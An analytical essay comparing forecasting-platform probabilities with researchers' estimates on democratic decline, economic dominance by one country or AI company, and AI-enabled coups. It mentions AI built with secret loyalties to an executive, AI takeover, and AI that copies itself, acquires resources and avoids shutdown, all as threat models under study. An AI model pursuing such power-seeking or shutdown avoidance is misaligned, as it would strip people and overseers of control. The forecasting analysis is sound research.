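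### Why the average isn't the chance of dictatorship

An index of 39% means forecasters expect about 15 of the 39 events to happen. This is true whether the events are independent or tend to happen together. When the period ends and each question has resolved Yes or No, the index becomes the share of events that happened. Since 11 of the 37 events still being tracked for 2025–26 had already happened by August 2026, the index for that period can't end much below 30%.

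Two countries can both have an index of 38% but very different chances of dictatorship. In one, 15 of the 39 events are certain and the other 24 are impossible, but voters can still remove the government, and the chance of dictatorship is zero. In the other, there is a 38% chance that a dictator takes power and all 39 events happen, and otherwise there is no dictator and none of the events happen.

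The United States currently partly resembles the first country. According to Bright Line Watch, Metaculus forecasters gave each of eight events at least a 75% chance of happening in 2027–28, including mass pardons of the president's allies and investigations of five or more leading universities. These eight alone add about 17 points to the index. All eight had already happened in 2025–26, yet 58% of the experts surveyed in July 2026 described American elections as free and fair.

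Equal weights make the index still harder to interpret. If the chance that the president suspends habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court, rose from 4% to 43%, the index would rise by one point. It would rise just as much if the chance that three competitive races hold no debates went from 20% to 59%. Giving the suspension a larger weight would help, but someone would have to decide how much worse it is than a lack of debates.

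Many indicators also count attempts that may fail. Bright Line Watch asked experts what would happen if the Justice Department announced an investigation or prosecution of a leading Democrat in 2027–28. They gave a 79% chance of charges but only a 7% chance of a conviction by the end of 2030. If a losing candidate for governor or senator refused to concede in 2026, they gave a 27% chance that the rightful winner would not take office on time, though Bright Line Watch considers that figure too high.

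The same survey included a more direct question about dictatorship. On average, the experts gave an 8% chance that in 2032 the United States would best fit the description of a system whose leaders can't be voted out and face no real checks, and a 27% chance that it would best fit one with unfair elections and weak checks. A country moving from free elections to either system could set off many of the same indicators.

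## How the crowd's numbers compare with researchers' estimates

Researchers who study AI and political power sometimes publish their own probability estimates. An estimate is comparable to a crowd forecast only if both cover nearly the same event, by a similar date and under the same conditions, and few pairs come close to meeting these criteria.

### The future of democracy

In 2021 the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel estimated a roughly 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies a thousand years from now than today, assuming that people and states still exist. He defines a proper democracy as a state where a large part of the population can vote, the count is more or less accurate, and the winners choose or become the state's most important leaders.

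He started from the fact that democracy has been common for only the last 200 of the roughly 5,000 years that states have existed. Other trends of that length have reversed, including the spread of democracy in ancient Greece and the rise of witch-hunting in early modern Europe.

He also expected automation to weaken democracy. According to one influential theory, industrialisation made elites more willing to share power because factories are harder to confiscate and divide than farmland, educated workers make their employers richer, and strikes or draft resistance can do serious damage. If machines did all the work and policing, ordinary people could no longer put pressure on elites by refusing to work or serve. They might also depend on state payments and vote for much more redistribution, so elites would have more to lose from elections.

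The Metaculus forecast for 2040 looks far more optimistic, with a median of 52.5% of the world's people living in democracies (29 forecasters, October 2025). But it covers only 15 years, and in January 2025 the crowd gave a 25% chance that the share would be below 42.6%. A share that low would be a substantial fall on EIU's index since Garfinkel wrote.

His estimate can be converted to the same period by assuming a constant annual risk and no recovery. He expected the decline within several centuries, and spreading the four-in-five chance over 300 years gives a risk of about 8% in any 15-year period. On these assumptions, the crowd's estimate of the risk through 2040 was higher than his.

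The Metaculus question about democracy five years after AGI is a better match for Garfinkel's argument about automation, and it also assumes that humanity survives. If its 13% median (36 forecasters, November 2025) is the share of people in liberal democracies, the crowd expected little change from 2023 and put the chance of a fall of more than about a third at 25%. Garfinkel's 80% is much higher, but five years is little more than one election cycle in many countries, and human labour might keep some of its value for longer. His definition of democracy is also broader than V-Dem's "liberal democracy".

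His forecast could come true through many separate dictatorships rather than global totalitarianism, and he did not predict that most people's lives would be miserable.

According to Econlib (2008), Bryan Caplan gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk much lower. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, Caplan's 5% implies about 0.4% by 2100. In December 2024, 145 Metaculus forecasters gave a world government a 6% chance. The two figures are compatible if about one in 15 such governments would be totalitarian and last at least a thousand years.

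### How one country could outgrow the rest

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how the country that leads in AI could dominate the world without a war or a coup, by growing until everyone else's economy was tiny by comparison. The argument is purely economic and leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to prevent this.

Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially. If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, the larger one stays ahead by the same ratio. AGI could change this if AI and robots can do all the work, because a country could then turn extra output directly into extra labour, which would produce more output again. Growth would become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself would keep rising. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

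Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k × Y(t), so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose a leading country produces 60 units of output, everyone else together produces 40, and k = 0.001. The leader starts by growing at 6% a year and the others at 4%.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
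|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives infinite output soon afterwards, so it can hold only until growth reaches a physical limit. Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

The leader needs more than half of world output to begin with. Otherwise, the remaining countries could trade with one another and grow faster as a bloc. The United States has about a quarter. But Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar change would give the United States about 70%. The US and its allies together already produce more than half.

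Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, would have to reproduce the work of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print advanced chips. But a country that grew fast enough could recover from even a large loss within a few years, and it could also reduce its trade gradually.

Forethought is least certain about how quickly technology would spread. Countries that are behind can copy inventions instead of developing their own, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. American companies would compete to sell AI services abroad, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. A German manufacturer might use an American AI system to learn how to build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, a government would have to block sales that made its own country richer.

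Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks this is most likely if the US and its allies extend their chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the US might also make the effort.

A leading country could also claim resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. If countries divided the rest in proportion to their economies, a country with 60% of world output would still have 60%. Its share would rise only if the first to arrive could take nearly everything. But even a proportional split would make its lead permanent, because other countries could no longer catch up by copying its technology.

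No crowd forecast addresses this conclusion directly, but a related one suggests where the crowd and Forethought might disagree. Forethought thinks one country could produce nearly all of the world's output only if growth eventually became fast enough to double output every couple of years, or about 41% a year. In October 2026, 35 Metaculus forecasters expected growth of 7.4% a year in the five years after AGI, which would double output in about ten years. The forecasters may think superexponential growth won't happen or will start later.

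### Whether a company could do the same

A company would have a much harder task. No company today earns as much as 1% of world output, according to 80,000 Hours. In Forethought's scenario, an AI company first gains a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating its own research and buying most of the world's computer chips. It then has to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before competitors catch up or the government steps in.

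The world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion, far too much for a company to buy. Forethought imagines a company that starts with $1 trillion of it and has nine months to build more. If its robots and factories could double their own number every month, it would end with $512 trillion. Forethought thought such rapid doubling unlikely and estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double after AGI. It later said faster doubling was more plausible than it had first thought, because AI might improve its own software far beyond the level of AGI before the expansion began. Overall, it judged that a company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably wouldn't.

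Forethought's "unlikely" is compatible with the 6% chance of company dominance on Metaculus (70 forecasters, November 2025), though it would fit 1% or 20% just as well. Forethought also gives no deadline, while the Metaculus question is about the world five years after AGI. If capital doubled once a year, the company's $1 trillion would grow to only $32 trillion in that time. To reach $400 trillion, it would have to double about every seven months, even if nobody else built anything. Forecasters who gave 6% must therefore expect faster expansion than Forethought's original estimate, a much larger starting stock, or a resolver who would accept less than half of the world economy as dominance.

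### Estimates of an AI-enabled coup

Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, has given the clearest estimate of the chance of such a coup. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, released on July 17, 2025, the interviewer asked him about the next 30 years. He answered, "I would guess it's 10% or something", according to the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. He was thinking of the United States, and guessed about 2% if he ignored AI and considered only existing political trends. He said there was some risk within five years but gave no figure.

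Three weeks later, in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson repeated the 10%, this time with no end date, and called it "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would control superintelligent AI and that their leaders would want more power. He was less sure that an executive would build secret loyalties into AI systems, or that the plan would work. If two such steps had a 40% chance each, the combined chance would be 16%. While explaining this, he wondered whether his estimate should be higher, since a coup could come from either a company or the president.

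No crowd forecast measures the same thing as this estimate. Manifold's market on whether the United States will become a dictatorship by 2100 stood at 26% in November 2025, with 14 traders. That is close to the estimate, since 10% over 30 years becomes 23% by 2100 at a constant annual rate. But the similarity means little because the market could resolve Yes without AI, a coup or even a dictatorship. Davidson also doesn't expect the risk to stay constant. He thinks the danger will pass if countries deploy AI systems designed to preserve the balance of power throughout government and the military.

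Davidson's figure is also of little use for estimating the chance of world control. He thinks the US is unlikely to take complete economic and strategic control of the world unless a coup happens there first, because American companies would compete for foreign customers and many powerful Americans are committed to democracy and trade. A dictator could overrule them. If Davidson is right, American dominance is more likely after a coup than without one, but he doesn't say how much more likely.

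His co-authors Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar don't appear to have published probabilities. Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours describes the chance of extreme power concentration as "high enough to be very concerning" but far from guaranteed. In a later interview there, she described a future that no question about coups would capture, in which elections continue but AI systems owned by technology companies influence which candidates the parties nominate.

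### Numbers that combine different outcomes

Several other figures seem to measure the same danger but include much else. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave an 18% chance that power centralization would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 if governments and organisations took no new measures against AI risks. Authoritarian lock-in would count as catastrophic, but so would financial losses of more than $100 billion, such as those from a monopoly that overcharged its customers by a little over $20 billion a year for five years. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn that some experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm, such as financial loss, at the expense of others.

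In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs too powerful to stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate it, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently limits human potential, or about 24% overall if every AI that wants to eliminate humanity succeeds. The 30% covers partly misaligned AI, AI that serves a regime with abhorrent values, and disasters such as a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence. He doesn't estimate these separately, but he finds a corporate coup hard to imagine because the chief executive, alignment researchers and security staff would all have to conspire. A government coup worries him more. He also thinks most successful coups would turn out fine, since a dictator with unlimited wealth and complete security would have little reason to be cruel.

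A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability of either human extinction or "permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 respondents. These figures may not include the risk of a human dictator using AI, since that would disempower most people but probably not the species.

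| Estimate | Figure | Period | Would a human dictatorship count? | Would rule by AI count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson: AI-enabled coup in the US | 10% | 30 years from 2025 | Yes, if its leaders used AI to seize power | No |
| Davidson: takeover by AI itself | About 10% | None given | No | Yes |
| Saeri and colleagues: catastrophe from power centralization | 18% | To late 2030 | Yes, if it caused enough harm | Unclear |
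| Astral Codex Ten: human potential permanently limited, if AI doesn't eliminate humanity | 30% | None given | Yes, if its values were abhorrent | Yes |
| 2023 survey: extinction or disempowerment caused by AI | 5% | None given | Probably not | Yes |

The first row is the only estimate limited to people using AI to seize power. Davidson gave two separate figures, which happen to be similar. Hadshar calls the distinction between rule by people and rule by AI mainly practical, because similar forces could lead to either. The distinction matters a great deal for forecasts, because the same event could resolve a question about one as Yes and a question about the other as No.

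### Why the groups may differ

People who choose to work on a risk tend to think it is large. An audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean of 50.5% on a slightly reworded version of the 2023 survey question, about three times the AI researchers' mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, though the audience also answered more than two years later. Similarly, Davidson's number comes from one person who studies coups professionally, while a Metaculus median reflects many people with no particular interest in them. Forecasters on a platform may also lower their answers because of selective resolution, which doesn't affect someone who gives an unscored estimate on a podcast.

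The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether more evidence and discussion would bring such groups together. It ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why, with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The median gap between the two sides on the chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 was 22.7 percentage points.

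The participants looked for questions whose answers would narrow this gap. The best one that would settle by 2030 was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected its answer to close about 1.2 points of the gap, or 5%. This averages over both possible answers, so one could have a larger effect. For example, if Yes had a 20% chance and would close six points, and No would close none, the average would also be 1.2. Closing the whole gap would take about 19 equally useful questions, if their effects added up.

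The two sides were much closer when they considered a wider range of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including a steep fall in human well-being. The worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%, so much of their disagreement was about how soon things might go wrong.

Experts and superforecasters also differed widely in the institute's 2022 tournament. The median subject expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, while the median superforecaster put them at 1% and 9%. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 3% among AI experts and about 0.4% among superforecasters.

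Neither study appears to have asked about loss of freedom as an outcome in itself. The adversarial collaboration defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an irreversible collapse of the population or economy. A global dictatorship with a healthy population and a growing economy would not count as a catastrophe in either study. Someone could agree with the superforecasters on every extinction question and still think such a regime likely.

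### Faster AI and the political step

The crowd's record on AI progress is poor. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most but also underestimated progress. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

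This is a good reason to expect AGI sooner than superforecasters do, but it has much less bearing on what people will do with AGI. The 6% for company dominance already assumes that AGI has arrived. If a forecaster kept that estimate but became certain that AGI would arrive in time, the overall probability would rise to at most 6%.

Faster progress could change the conditional estimate too, depending on the route to power. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that a company would probably need an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself and one developer gets far ahead, before it could build a secret robot army and take over the world. A forecaster who has underestimated the speed of AI research may also have underestimated this risk. But a president could make military AI systems loyal to him or her personally even if progress were slower and several companies sold equally good systems.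 The outcome would depend mainly on whether courts, legislators, officers or the companies stopped the president.

Todd's comparison doesn't test anyone's judgement about those institutions, and people who know them well can be too pessimistic, as Bright Line Watch's experts have been. A forecaster could therefore expect AGI too late and overestimate the risk of a coup, and these errors could partly cancel out in an estimate of the chance of an AI-enabled coup.
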